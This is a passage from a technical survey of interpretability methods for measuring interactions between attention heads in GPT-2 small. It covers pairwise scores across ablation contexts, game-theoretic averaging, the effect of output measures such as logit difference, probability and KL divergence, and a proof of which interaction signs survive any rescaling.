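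Vaidyanathan and colleagues also looked at 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into network weights. Researchers use these models as benchmarks because they know exactly what each part does. In 99 of the 129, INT was nearly zero for every component and every input. This is because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, where the components rarely affect one another. A method that ignores context can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model.

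### Interactions between particular heads

INT treats everything around a head as a single unit. To find out which other heads are responsible, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured xINT for particular pairs and groups. This experiment produced the 36 positive scores between S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them (all negative in xINT). The highest score, +0.503, is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Even the lowest, between heads 7.3 and 2.2, has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

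The score is negative for heads 8.6 and 10.7, a chain whose last link is harmful, and for the other seven pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. The eight scores range from −0.112 to −0.630 (positive in xINT). INT doesn't distinguish these chains from the helpful ones, because it is positive for both the early heads and the negative name movers.

Head 10.7 does more harm when its whole bypass is corrupted (−1.61) than when the bypass is clean (−1.25), but only half as much as in the clean case when a single S-inhibition head, 8.6, is ablated (−0.62). These results differ because the −1.61 comes from inserting a saved output that 10.7 computed with the S-inhibition heads working, whereas in the ablation experiment 10.7 has to compute its output without 8.6 working normally. xINT therefore measures both how the network uses a head's output and how the head depends on others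 to produce it, while INT measures only the first.

The backup heads show how little we can learn from INT about *which* components interact. The right-hand column gives each head's interaction score with the three name movers as a group, converted from xINT.

| Backup head | INT | Score with the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | +0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | −0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.009 |
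| 10.6 | −0.132 | −0.097 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | −0.260 |
| 11.2 | +0.002 | −0.596 |

The first four heads are the ones that behave like name movers, and their negative INT suggests that they substitute for something in the clean network. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 do not substitute for the name movers, because their effects are about the same whether or not the name movers are ablated. Of these four, only 10.6 has a noticeably larger effect when the name movers are ablated. Head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers are intact and raises it by 0.24 when they are ablated, although its INT alone would make it look wholly independent.

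Negative name mover 10.7 changes sign in the same way, from −1.25 to +0.27. Its score with the name movers is −1.52, far larger in magnitude than any backup head's. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation, which uses changes of this kind to find backups.

The same thing happens to the 118 heads outside the circuit as a group. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, an xINT of −2.52. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone (3.68 against 4.75 on average), and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Whether the outside heads help with the task depends on the state of the circuit.

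### Averaging over contexts

Cooperative game theory has standard ways to combine a pair's many scores into one. They apply here because a function that assigns a value to each set of components has the same form as one that assigns a value to each team of players. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that two of the best-known summaries, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, are both weighted averages of a pair's score over all its contexts. The Banzhaf index weights every context equally. The Shapley index divides the weight equally among the possible context *sizes*, then equally among the contexts of each size.

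Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed another set of weights. Their index averages the pair's score over all orders of the components, with only the components that come before both members of the pair left intact. With three components, k comes before both i and j in a third of the orders, so the score with k intact gets a weight of 1/3 and the score with k ablated gets 2/3. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices both weight these two scores equally.

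The table applies these summaries to the two voting examples and to a third case, three-way XOR, in which the right answer is 1 if an odd number of three input bits are 1:

| | Third component votes against | Majority of three | Three-way XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k intact | +1 | −1 | +1/2 |
| Score with k ablated | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf index | 0 | 0 | +1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor index for pairs | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1/6 |

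In the voting examples, i and j interact as strongly as two components can, but their Shapley index is zero because their scores in the two contexts cancel. A zero would normally suggest that they work independently. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the zero for majority voting, where the outcome depends only on interaction, and prefer an index that gives each pair 1/3. But 1/3 isn't the pair's score in either context. It is positive because the index gives more weight to the context with k ablated. In the first example, the same weights give −1/3 to a pair that scores +1 in the intact network.

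Aghilar and colleagues prove a theorem about three-way XOR, using a model that computes it perfectly and replacing each missing input with a random bit. A single random bit makes the parity of all three random, so the average prediction is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present. With k missing, all four runs give 1/2, and the score for the pair i and j is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. With k present, only the run with both i and j gives the right answer, which may be 1 or 0, so the score is +1/2 or −1/2. The Shapley index averages this score with the zero from the k-missing case, which gives +1/4 or −1/4.

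According to the theorem, some indices give zero for each of these pairs and others give plus or minus 1/4. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed number per pair cannot distinguish unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. They limit the theorem to this example and similar functions, whose whole effect comes from interactions among three or more inputs.

The sign in the theorem depends on the correct answer, not on synergy or redundancy, because the value function is the model's *prediction*, which rises from 1/2 when the answer is 1 and falls from 1/2 when it is 0. If the value function measures performance instead, as in the table, a drop in average squared error from 1/2 to 0 always counts as an improvement, so the score is always positive.

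Aghilar and colleagues attribute the zero to the Shapley-Taylor index, among others, but by Dhamdhere and colleagues' formula, that index gives zero only if the analysis also reports triples. If the analysis stops at pairs, the index divides the three-way term among them, and each pair gets plus or minus 1/6. The scores 0, 1/6 and 1/4 therefore describe the same pair in the same model, with different weights on two contexts. Reporting the two contexts separately, 0 without the third bit and 1/2 with it, would avoid this dependence on the weights.

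A good argument for averaging comes from genetics, where researchers ask whether the effects of two mutations add up. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* argues for averaging interactions over all genetic backgrounds because a reference genotype is only one of many, and results that depend on it don't generalise. For four mutations in a potassium channel, the average size of the pairwise terms was 7.91 when measured from a single reference genotype and 1.98 after averaging. The three-way terms fell from 11.08 to 1.79, while the four-way term was 19.07 by either method. The large pairwise terms from the reference genotype were mostly a by-product of the four mutations acting as a unit.

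This argument is weaker for a neural network, which has a natural reference state because people use it with every component intact. In a study of ten heads, the context with all eight other heads intact has a weight of 1/256 in the Banzhaf index, 1/9 in the Shapley index and 1/45 in the Shapley-Taylor index. The rest of the weight goes to networks with some of those eight heads ablated, which exist only during the experiment. An average is a reasonable measure of whether two heads interact in general, but its sign can differ from that of their interaction in the intact network.

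### Taking extremes over contexts

Aghilar and colleagues' own solution is to report two numbers for each pair. Synergy, S, is the pair's highest positive score in any context, and redundancy, R, is the size of its most negative score. Each is zero if the pair never has a score of the corresponding sign. For three-way XOR, S is 1/2 and R is 0. In both voting examples, S and R are each 1, which reveals the sign change that averaging hides.

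They applied this to their ten IOI heads, using five samples of 30 prompts each. Because they ran every subset of the heads, they didn't have to estimate the extremes from a selection of contexts.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Mean S | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction with previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
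| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Name mover with S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |

The first four rows are the most informative, because one of the two numbers is practically zero and the sign hardly depends on context. Heads that feed the S-inhibition heads are complements whatever else is ablated, which agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 36 pairs. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 are substitutes in every context, which fits their role as two routes for the same signal.

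For name movers, both numbers are well above zero. Either the same pairs change sign between contexts or the group contains pairs with different signs, and the means don't show which.

Some of the paper's descriptions don't match these figures. It calls pairs of heads with the same role redundancy-dominated, but S is larger than R for two name movers and five times as large for two S-inhibition heads. It also reports that heads 5.5 and 7.3 have the highest S − R of any pair, about +0.193, but the four pairs that combine an induction head with an S-inhibition head average 0.380.

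Aghilar and colleagues also profiled each head by its gain, the amount it adds to performance, in all 512 contexts. They define redundancy as the gain when the other nine heads are ablated minus the lowest gain in any context. Name mover 9.6 has by far the highest redundancy, 1.368. It adds 0.153 to the logit difference when the other nine are ablated and lowers it by 1.214 in its worst context. A substitute can reduce a head's gain to zero but not below, so at most 0.153 of the 1.368 can come from another head doing the same job. The rest arises because 9.6 lowers performance in some contexts, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found.

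The paper's main finding about single heads is that 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 show almost no effect under ordinary patching but have large synergies. This finding depends on which other heads are ablated. Aghilar and colleagues equate ordinary patching with the gain from leaving one head intact while the other nine are ablated, and for 9.9 that gain is −0.05. The more common experiment ablates one head in an otherwise intact network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank the three heads twelfth, tenth and seventh out of 144 in that experiment, though they use a different ablation baseline.

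The −0.05 is also much lower than the 2.58 that 9.9 adds in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' denoising experiment, where it is again the only head restored. Different baselines and different sets of ablated heads may account for some of the gap. But the denoising experiment inserts an output that 9.9 computed with input from the S-inhibition heads, whereas Aghilar and colleagues ablate all four of those heads before 9.9 computes its output.

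Extreme scores overstate interactions in several ways. A single unusual context out of 256 can determine S or R, even if the pair scores close to zero in the other 255. Measurement error also pushes both numbers up. If a pair's true score were zero in every context and the 256 errors were independent, the highest measured score would still average about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Studying more heads can also raise S and R but cannot lower them, because it adds contexts without removing any, provided that the heads outside the study stay intact.

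The paper's interaction maps plot S − R, which may not correspond to any state of the network because the highest and lowest scores usually come from different contexts. In both voting examples, S − R is zero, the same misleading value as the Shapley index.

When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 circuit heads, 204 of the 325 pairs had a positive S − R and 121 had a negative one. Pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head averaged −0.877, which the paper lists as redundancy. These pairs are the chains with a harmful last link described above, so looking at more contexts did not correct the label. For the ten heads, the paper could have used the 1,024 measured values to report each pair's score in the intact network and the share of contexts in which the pair's score is positive.

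## Logits, probabilities and other output measures

The choice of prompts, ablation baseline and context fixes the four runs behind an interaction score. Each run produces a full set of logits, which the researcher must still reduce to one number. That number can be the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, the share of prompts the model gets right, or the distance between the ablated output and the original one. The interaction score from the same four runs can be negative on one measure, zero on another and positive on a third.

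### The curvature rule

Suppose the rest of the network puts the right answer c logits ahead of the wrong one. Head i adds a to this lead, head j adds b, and neither affects what the other adds. The score in logit difference is then (c + a + b) − (c + a) − (c + b) + c = 0. If the researcher instead reports some function g of the logit difference, such as a probability, the score becomes

I = [g(c + a + b) − g(c + b)] − [g(c + a) − g(c)]

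Each bracket is the change in g when the logit difference moves by a, and the first bracket starts b further along the curve. On a straight line the two changes are equal and the score is zero. On a curve, the score depends on how much the slope changes between the two starting points. Writing each change as an integral of the slope g′, and each change of slope as an integral of the second derivative g″, gives

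I = ∫₀ᵃ [g′(c + b + s) − g′(c + s)] ds = ∫₀ᵃ ∫₀ᵇ g″(c + s + t) dt ds = a × b × (average of g″)

The average covers the range of logit differences across the four runs, with most of its weight in the middle. The sign of the score therefore depends on whether the two heads shift the logit difference in the same direction and on which way the curve bends over that range.

With only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the logit difference. This S-shaped curve bends upwards when p is below one half and downwards when p is above it. In the table, two heads each add 2 logits, and the rest of the model makes one of three different contributions. The middle columns give the probability of the right answer.

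| Rest of the model (logits) | Neither head | One head | Both heads | Score in probability | Score in log-probability | Score in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 | −0.46 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 | −0.46 | 0 |

The heads do the same thing in every row. In the first row they look like substitutes in probability, because one head alone brings the model close to certainty and leaves little for the other to add. In the last row they look like complements, because one head alone raises the probability only slightly above zero. The interaction in the middle row is zero because the curve is symmetric, so its upward and downward bends cancel over that range.

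Log-probability, by contrast, always makes two helpful heads whose logit effects simply add look like substitutes, because its second derivative with respect to the logit, −p(1 − p), is negative everywhere. The scores at 0 and −4 are equal because p(1 − p) is the same at x and −x.

All these signs reverse if one head pushes against the right answer, because a × b is then negative. Suppose the rest of the model contributes 2 logits, head i adds 2 and head j subtracts 2. The logit difference is 2 with both heads intact, 4 with only i, 0 with only j and 2 with neither. The score is 0.881 − 0.982 − 0.500 + 0.881 = +0.28 in probability and +0.46 in log-probability. A name mover and a negative name mover could therefore look like complements even if neither affects the other.

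Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version of the rule for a head and its bypass. They multiply the change in the head's output by the average matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, and then by the change in the bypass. Those second derivatives combine the curvature of the later layers with that of the measure, and the score alone doesn't separate the two. When they moved six IOI heads gradually from clean to corrupted outputs, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

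The same problem arises in attributing a prediction to its inputs. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows this for a model whose log-odds are a sum of separate feature effects. In such a model, a feature's Shapley value (its average contribution over all contexts) depends on the other features' values when the output is a probability or a yes-or-no decision, but not when it is in log-odds.

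### Ceilings and floors

A probability must lie between zero and one, which limits the effect an intervention can show. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this limit could prevent some components from being detected. They changed the second "John" to "Mary" in indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, which changed the right answer. They then restored each head's original output in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

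Logit difference and KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two output distributions) both detected the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Probability missed 11.10, whose effect of −0.022 did not reach the cutoff of −0.027. The model gave the original answer a probability of 0.03 on the altered sentences, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both negative heads, while logit difference still detected them.

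KL divergence isn't a reliable fix for this. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names but kept the second "John". KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative head. Probability detected only name mover 9.9, and logit difference detected all five heads.

A floor can also make independent components appear to interact. When the probability is close to zero, it grows almost exponentially with the logit difference, so contributions that add to the logit difference multiply the probability. If the probability starts at 0.0005, one head that adds 2 logits raises it to 0.0037, and two such heads working independently raise it to 0.027. The joint gain is about four times the sum of the single gains.

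Measuring effects in probability makes another of Zhang and Nanda's results harder to interpret. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and restored the original MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They restored blocks of adjacent layers together, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for blocks of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. These effects are gains in probability, so a joint effect above the sum indicates that the layers are complements.

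The probability curve could produce ratios of this size by itself. If five layers each added half a logit, starting from a logit difference of −4, the joint gain in probability would be 2.9 times the sum. But Zhang and Nanda report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the peak of the summed effects across their combinations of block size, type of corruption and output measure, including logit difference, so the curve doesn't seem to explain everything. They suggest that restoring a block keeps corrupted information from flowing through it, or that several layers jointly perform a step that no single layer can. These ratios compare two peaks that may fall at different layers, so they are not interaction scores for a particular block.

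The choice of measure also affected which token position seemed more important. With the same noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but 0.77 times when measured in logit difference.

### Accuracy and other thresholds

Accuracy is the extreme case of saturation, because on a single prompt it is 1 if the right answer has the highest logit and 0 otherwise. With only two possible answers, the score for the two heads that each add 2 logits depends on what the rest of the model contributes to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If the rest contributes −1, either head is enough to make the total positive, and the pair scores −1 like a perfect OR pair. If the rest contributes −3, it takes both heads, and the pair scores +1 like a perfect AND pair. If the rest contributes +1 or −5, the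 heads don't affect the answer and the score is 0.

Averaged over a set of prompts, the score for this pair is the share of prompts that need both heads minus the share that need exactly one. A score computed on accuracy therefore depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. Easy prompts tend to make additive components look redundant, and hard ones tend to make them look synergistic.

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time. If the logit differences followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 1.45. Removing a head that adds 1.5 to the logit difference on every prompt would then lower accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Removing two such heads would lower it by 34 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, even though their contributions to the logit difference add exactly.

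Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same problem with single interventions. A component that contributes a lot can appear useless because it doesn't carry the answer over the threshold, and one of many contributors can appear decisive because it does. They compare several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and is insensitive to everything else. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and its log-probability levels off after that. Readers who each saw only one of these curves could place the crucial step at different layers.

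A threshold can be useful alongside a continuous measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) records whether a patch makes the right answer the highest of four options, and also how far the right answer's logit moves relative to the mean of the options. The second measure can detect movement toward the right answer even when the patch doesn't make it the highest.

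### KL divergence and other distances

Some prompts have no single right answer. For these, researchers often measure how far an ablation has moved the whole output distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution over tokens and q the ablated one,

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

summed over all tokens x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) averages it over every token of a response, on the grounds that it suits open-ended prompts where correctness has no clear definition. Heimersheim and Nanda mention another attraction. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads can outperform the full model, which makes it look better than a faithful copy, and KL penalises a departure in either direction.

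But KL curves too. Take two possible answers, an intact model that gives each of them a probability of one half, and two ablations that each lower the logit difference by 1:

| Run | Logit difference | KL from the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | 0 |
| First ablated | −1 | 0.120 |
| Second ablated | −1 | 0.120 |
| Both ablated | −2 | 0.434 |

The excess damage in KL is 0.434 − 0.120 − 0.120 = +0.194, which looks like redundancy, but the excess in logit difference is zero. For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift, so two equal shifts in the same direction do nearly four times the damage of one. If the ablations instead shift the logit difference by −1 and +1, they cancel. The joint KL is then 0 and the excess is 0 − 0.120 − 0.120 = −0.240, which looks like a chain even though the two heads are independent.

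When there are two possible answers and the ablations have additive effects on the logits, KL divergence and lost log-probability give the same interaction score. The two measures differ only by a constant and a multiple of the logit difference, neither of which contributes to the score. KL therefore has the same bias towards redundancy as log-probability.

Over a whole vocabulary, the bias depends on how similar the two ablations' effects are. If each ablation adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, the excess in KL is the covariance of these amounts across tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities and averaged over the range between the four runs. Ablations therefore look redundant if they shift the same tokens in the same way, and additive if their effects are unrelated.

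*Gotta Catch them all* measured the effects of ten heads with KL and found a joint effect 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of the individual effects for two kinds of sycophancy. For ten small, additive effects of equal size, the expected ratio is 1 + 9r, where r is the average correlation between two heads' logit changes. A ratio of 1.27 therefore needs a correlation of only 0.03, and 1.48 needs about 0.05. The "cross-head dependencies" that the paper infers are possible, but ten heads that don't interact would give the same ratios if their logit changes were slightly positively correlated. The ratio of 0.963 for a third kind of sycophancy, which the paper describes as approximately additive, doesn't establish independence either.

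One way to avoid this problem is to measure each ablation's effect from the run just before it, instead of always from the intact run. To find backups for a set of heads, Gong and colleagues compare the logits just before and just after they ablate a candidate, first with the set intact and then with it ablated. They square each change in logits, weighting tokens by their probability in the intact model, and subtract the first result from the second. In the example above, the second ablation lowers the logit difference by 1 whether or not the first has happened. Its squared effect is 0.25 both times, so the growth is correctly zero. Measured in KL from the intact run, the same ablation adds 0.120 if it is done first and 0.314 if it is done second.

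In tests by Gong and colleagues, their score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time with the probability weights and 90.5% with plain squared distances, so the weighting matters less than the comparison. The score still measures only size, so a head whose effect grows in the harmful direction counts as much as one that takes over the lost function.

Taking absolute values causes the opposite bias. Kendiukhov's ratios of joint to summed effects in Geneformer, 0.59 for triplets of features and 0.74 for pairs, ignore the signs of the effects. When effects are additive, their joint size can never exceed the sum of their separate sizes, and it is smaller whenever the signs differ. For example, additive effects of +1 and −1 have a joint size of 0 and a summed size of 2.

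How far the average joint size falls below the average summed size depends on the mix of signs. If the effects add exactly and follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, the ratio is 1/√3, or 0.58, for three features and 1/√2, or 0.71, for two. These figures are close to Kendiukhov's. The match may be a coincidence, since features from one pathway could well have effects of the same sign. We would need the signed effects to distinguish cancellation from a real interaction.

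### Planted AND and OR rules

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested which output measure works best when the right answer is known. The test used typed decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay gave them routine medical notes and a rule, such as that any note containing the code word "saffron" must count as an emergency. Some rules required either of two words or any of three, and others required both of two words. The test removed words from the input, not components from the network, so it is evidence about the choice of output measure but only indirect evidence about attention heads.

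For each note that a model classified according to the rule, Delaunay selected the five words with the largest individual contributions and ran the model on all 32 subsets of them. Delaunay then scored each pair with the Shapley interaction index, once in probability and once in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is the logit difference when there are two answers. The table gives the share of cases, pooled over six models, in which the analysis recovered the rule by finding the right words and the right sign.

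| Rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| Any of three words | 0.825 | 0.963 |
| Both of two words | 1.000 | 0.911 |

On the OR rules, the models were often close to certain. One model gave the emergency answer a probability above 0.95 in 94% of cases. When the probability is that high, even a large fall in log-odds changes it little. A fall from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. For rules with two words, the sign of the interaction score was still right 98.8% of the time with either probability or log-odds. The advantage of log-odds was that they better distinguished the true pair of code words from other pairs.

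On the AND rule, probability recovered every case. Log-odds did worse because they magnify differences between probabilities near zero. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes no practical difference to the decision, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Delaunay raised probabilities below 0.0001 to that value to avoid infinite log-odds, and attributes noise in the AND results to this clipping. Probability's insensitivity near zero hid negative heads from Zhang and Nanda, but it was useful here because it hid variation unrelated to the rule.

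Saturation isn't the whole explanation. A general language model built on the same base as one of the decision models was just as close to certainty on the OR rules, but using log-odds had no advantage for that model.

On the rule with three words, context affected recovery more than the choice between probability and log-odds. When Delaunay scored each pair with the other words present, recovery fell to 0.200 in probability and 0.175 in log-odds. The third code word still triggers the rule when the other two are removed, so all four runs give much the same result.

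Delaunay suggests a two-step procedure. The first step is to remove the other candidate words and score the pair in four runs to find the sign of the interaction. The second is to measure redundant pairs in log-odds and synergistic pairs in probability. The first step gave the right sign in 98% to 100% of cases, but the cases tested were explicit rules about known words, and few components in a language model are likely to follow such clear-cut rules.

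### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for work on mechanisms, mainly because it is close to linear in the residual stream, where the components' outputs add up. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This raises the IOI logit difference by 1 whatever the other heads do, but it might raise the probability of "Mary" by 1 percentage point or 25, depending on how high that probability already was.

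The logit difference also removes changes that are irrelevant to the task. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model predict that a name comes next, but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. It raises the probability of "Mary" and lowers the probability of words that are not names, but leaves the logit difference between the two names unchanged.

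*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* tested how nearly additive the logit difference is. The experiment paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers in GPT-2 small and forced the outputs of both heads in each pair to chosen values. A name mover with a forced output cannot respond to the S-inhibition head, so the interaction score mainly measures how the rest of the network combines the two outputs. Over 31 runs, the typical score was 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest score within a run was typically 17% of that effect, and none exceeded about 0.30 logits. When the experiment was repeated on 24 new prompts, the typical size of the score was below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect in all eight sentence templates.

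By comparison, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found scores of up to 0.503 between S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them when every later head could respond. In these parts of the IOI circuit, a sizeable score in logit difference is therefore more likely to come from heads changing their behaviour than from the way the network adds up their outputs. Researchers want an output measure to have this property, but the experiment covers only one kind of connection in one small model.

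### Where the logit difference misleads

The final normalisation is one source of curvature. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a head that adds to the stream also shrinks everything else. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 unit towards the right answer and the rest of the stream contributes 2 units in an unrelated direction. After division by the length of the vector, the share pointing towards the right answer is 2 ÷ √8 = 0.71 with both heads intact, 1 ÷ √5 = 0.45 with one and 0 with neither. The score is 0.71 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0 = −0.19, so the heads look like substitutes. A single head usually makes up a much smaller part of the stream, which makes the effect smaller, but ablating a large group of heads could make it substantial.

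The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. If two heads belong to a chain that only lowers the logit of "John", their interaction score is positive when the wrong answer is "John" and zero when it is a name that doesn't occur in the sentence. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* compares the right answer with the mean of all options, which reduces this dependence. With four options, a component that lowers any one wrong option's logit by 1 raises the measure by 0.25. The mean is a linear function of the logits, so additive effects still have an interaction score of zero.

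Using the *highest* wrong answer is riskier, because which answer that is can change from run to run. Suppose that, with all heads intact, the right answer has a logit of 3 and two wrong answers, A and B, have logits of 0. One head lowers A's logit by 2, and another lowers B's by 2. The margin over the highest wrong answer is 3 with both heads intact, 1 with either ablated, and still 1 with both ablated. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +2, as if the heads depended on each other, although their effects on every logit are additive. Shreyas and colleagues used a margin of this kind for their medical models, so changes in the highest wrong answer may account for part of the +1.806 score between heads and anchors in AlphaMed-8B.

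A logit difference can also improve because an intervention has damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability on a corrupted prompt, so any indiscriminate damage will lower that probability and raise the difference. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 3 logits in the corrupted run, and restoring either of two components disrupts the computation enough to bring the difference to 0. Restoring both also gives 0. The score is 0 − 0 − 0 + (−3) = −3, the same as if either component could do the whole repair alone, even though neither has contributed any information about the right answer. Looking at the two logits or log-probabilities separately reveals the problem, because the value for the right answer hasn't risen.

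### When probability is the right measure

These arguments concern research into how a network computes its answer. Questions about the answer itself, such as how often a model will produce a harmful reply or whether two heads can be pruned without lowering an exam score, require a probability or an accuracy. If removing either head alone lowers accuracy by 7 points and removing both lowers it by 34, the heads are substitutes for the purpose of keeping the exam score up, but this doesn't show that one takes over the other's work.

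Log-odds can be misleading when the question is how much an ablation matters to the model's users. An ablation that raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand increases the log-odds by 2.3. One that raises it from 10% to 50% increases them by only 2.2, although that change matters far more to users.

Probability also suits tasks with many acceptable answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes tests of subject–verb agreement that measure how much probability moves from plural verbs to singular ones when the subject changes. The corresponding logit difference adds up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts those of the plural ones. This measure is linear, so additive effects stay additive, but it gives equal weight to common verbs and to obscure ones that the model would never use. A component could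 therefore raise it considerably without improving the model's grammar.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, since this takes very little compute compared with running the model. Researchers who save the logits from all four runs can later recalculate the score in logit difference, probability and log-probability, and check whether its sign stays the same.

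## Signs that no change of scale can reverse

Recomputing a score in logit difference, probability and log-probability tests only three of infinitely many possible scales. For some pairs of components, the ranking of the four runs determines the sign on every scale.

### The ordering test

A rescaling replaces each performance value x with g(x), where g is strictly increasing. Better runs still get higher values, but the gaps between them can grow or shrink. The even runs are those with both components intact or neither, and the odd runs are those with only one intact. The interaction score is the sum of the even runs' values minus the sum of the odd runs' values.

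The score is positive under every strictly increasing rescaling if and only if

- the larger even run is at least as high as the larger odd run,
- the smaller even run is at least as high as the smaller odd run, and
- at least one of these inequalities is strict.

It is negative under every rescaling if and only if the same holds with "even" and "odd" exchanged.

To prove this, write the rescaling as a sum of steps. A step at t is a function that equals 1 for values of at least t and 0 for lower ones. Let x₁ < x₂ < … < xₘ be the distinct values among the four runs. On these values, g equals the constant g(x₁) plus a step of height g(xₖ) − g(xₖ₋₁) at each xₖ from x₂ upwards. The constant cancels, because the score adds it twice and subtracts it twice. What remains is

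I = Σₖ [g(xₖ) − g(xₖ₋₁)] × [E(xₖ) − O(xₖ)]

where E(t) is the number of even runs with a value of at least t, and O(t) is the number of odd runs. The first bracket is always positive.

Suppose the even runs meet the three conditions. If one odd run reaches t, the larger even run does too, and if both odd runs reach t, so do both even runs. E is therefore never less than O. When t equals the value of an even run that is strictly higher than its odd counterpart, E is greater than O, so the sum is positive.

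Suppose the runs don't meet the conditions. If the even and odd runs have the same two values, the score is zero on every scale. Otherwise, some odd run is higher than its even counterpart, and O is greater than E at that odd run's value. A rescaling that makes the step up to that value much taller than all the others gives a negative score, so the score isn't positive on every scale. Exchanging "even" and "odd" proves the negative case.

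### Which pairs pass

Most pairs of helpful components fail. Usually the network does best with both intact and worst with neither, and the odd runs lie in between. The score is then

[g(both) − g(better odd run)] − [g(worse odd run) − g(neither)]

and its sign depends on whether the scale makes the top gap or the bottom gap larger. The made-up logit differences used earlier, 3.5, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.5, have a top gap of 0.4 and a bottom gap of 1.5. Their score is −1.1 in logit difference, −0.12 in probability (with two possible answers) and −4.7 in odds, but a curve that does nearly all of its rising between 3.1 and 3.5 would make it positive. To reverse the sign, a scale must stretch the top gap more than 3.75 times as much as the bottom one. This ratio gives some idea of how fragile a failing score is.

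No change of scale can reverse the sign of a pair's interaction score if ablating one component changes whether the other raises or lowers performance. Suppose component i raises performance when j is intact and lowers it when j is ablated. Performance is then higher with both components than with only j, and higher with neither than with only i, so the score is positive on every scale. If i instead lowers performance when j is intact and raises it when j is ablated, the score is negative on every scale. Backup head 11.2 is an example of this second case, since on average it helps only when the name movers are ablated.

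A pair also passes if a component has an effect in one context and none in the other. In a perfect AND pair, i does nothing without j, and in a perfect OR pair, i does nothing while j is intact. There are no other ways to pass, because matching the larger even run with the larger odd run, and the smaller with the smaller, always gives two measurements of the same component's effect, one with its partner intact and one without.

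The AND and OR cases depend on exact equality. In the earlier example, the backup replaces 0.7 of what the main component did, and the two qualify as substitutes because ablating the idle backup has no effect. If ablating it lowered performance by even 0.01, they would no longer qualify, although a scale would have to stretch the top gap more than 70 times as much as the bottom one to reverse the sign.

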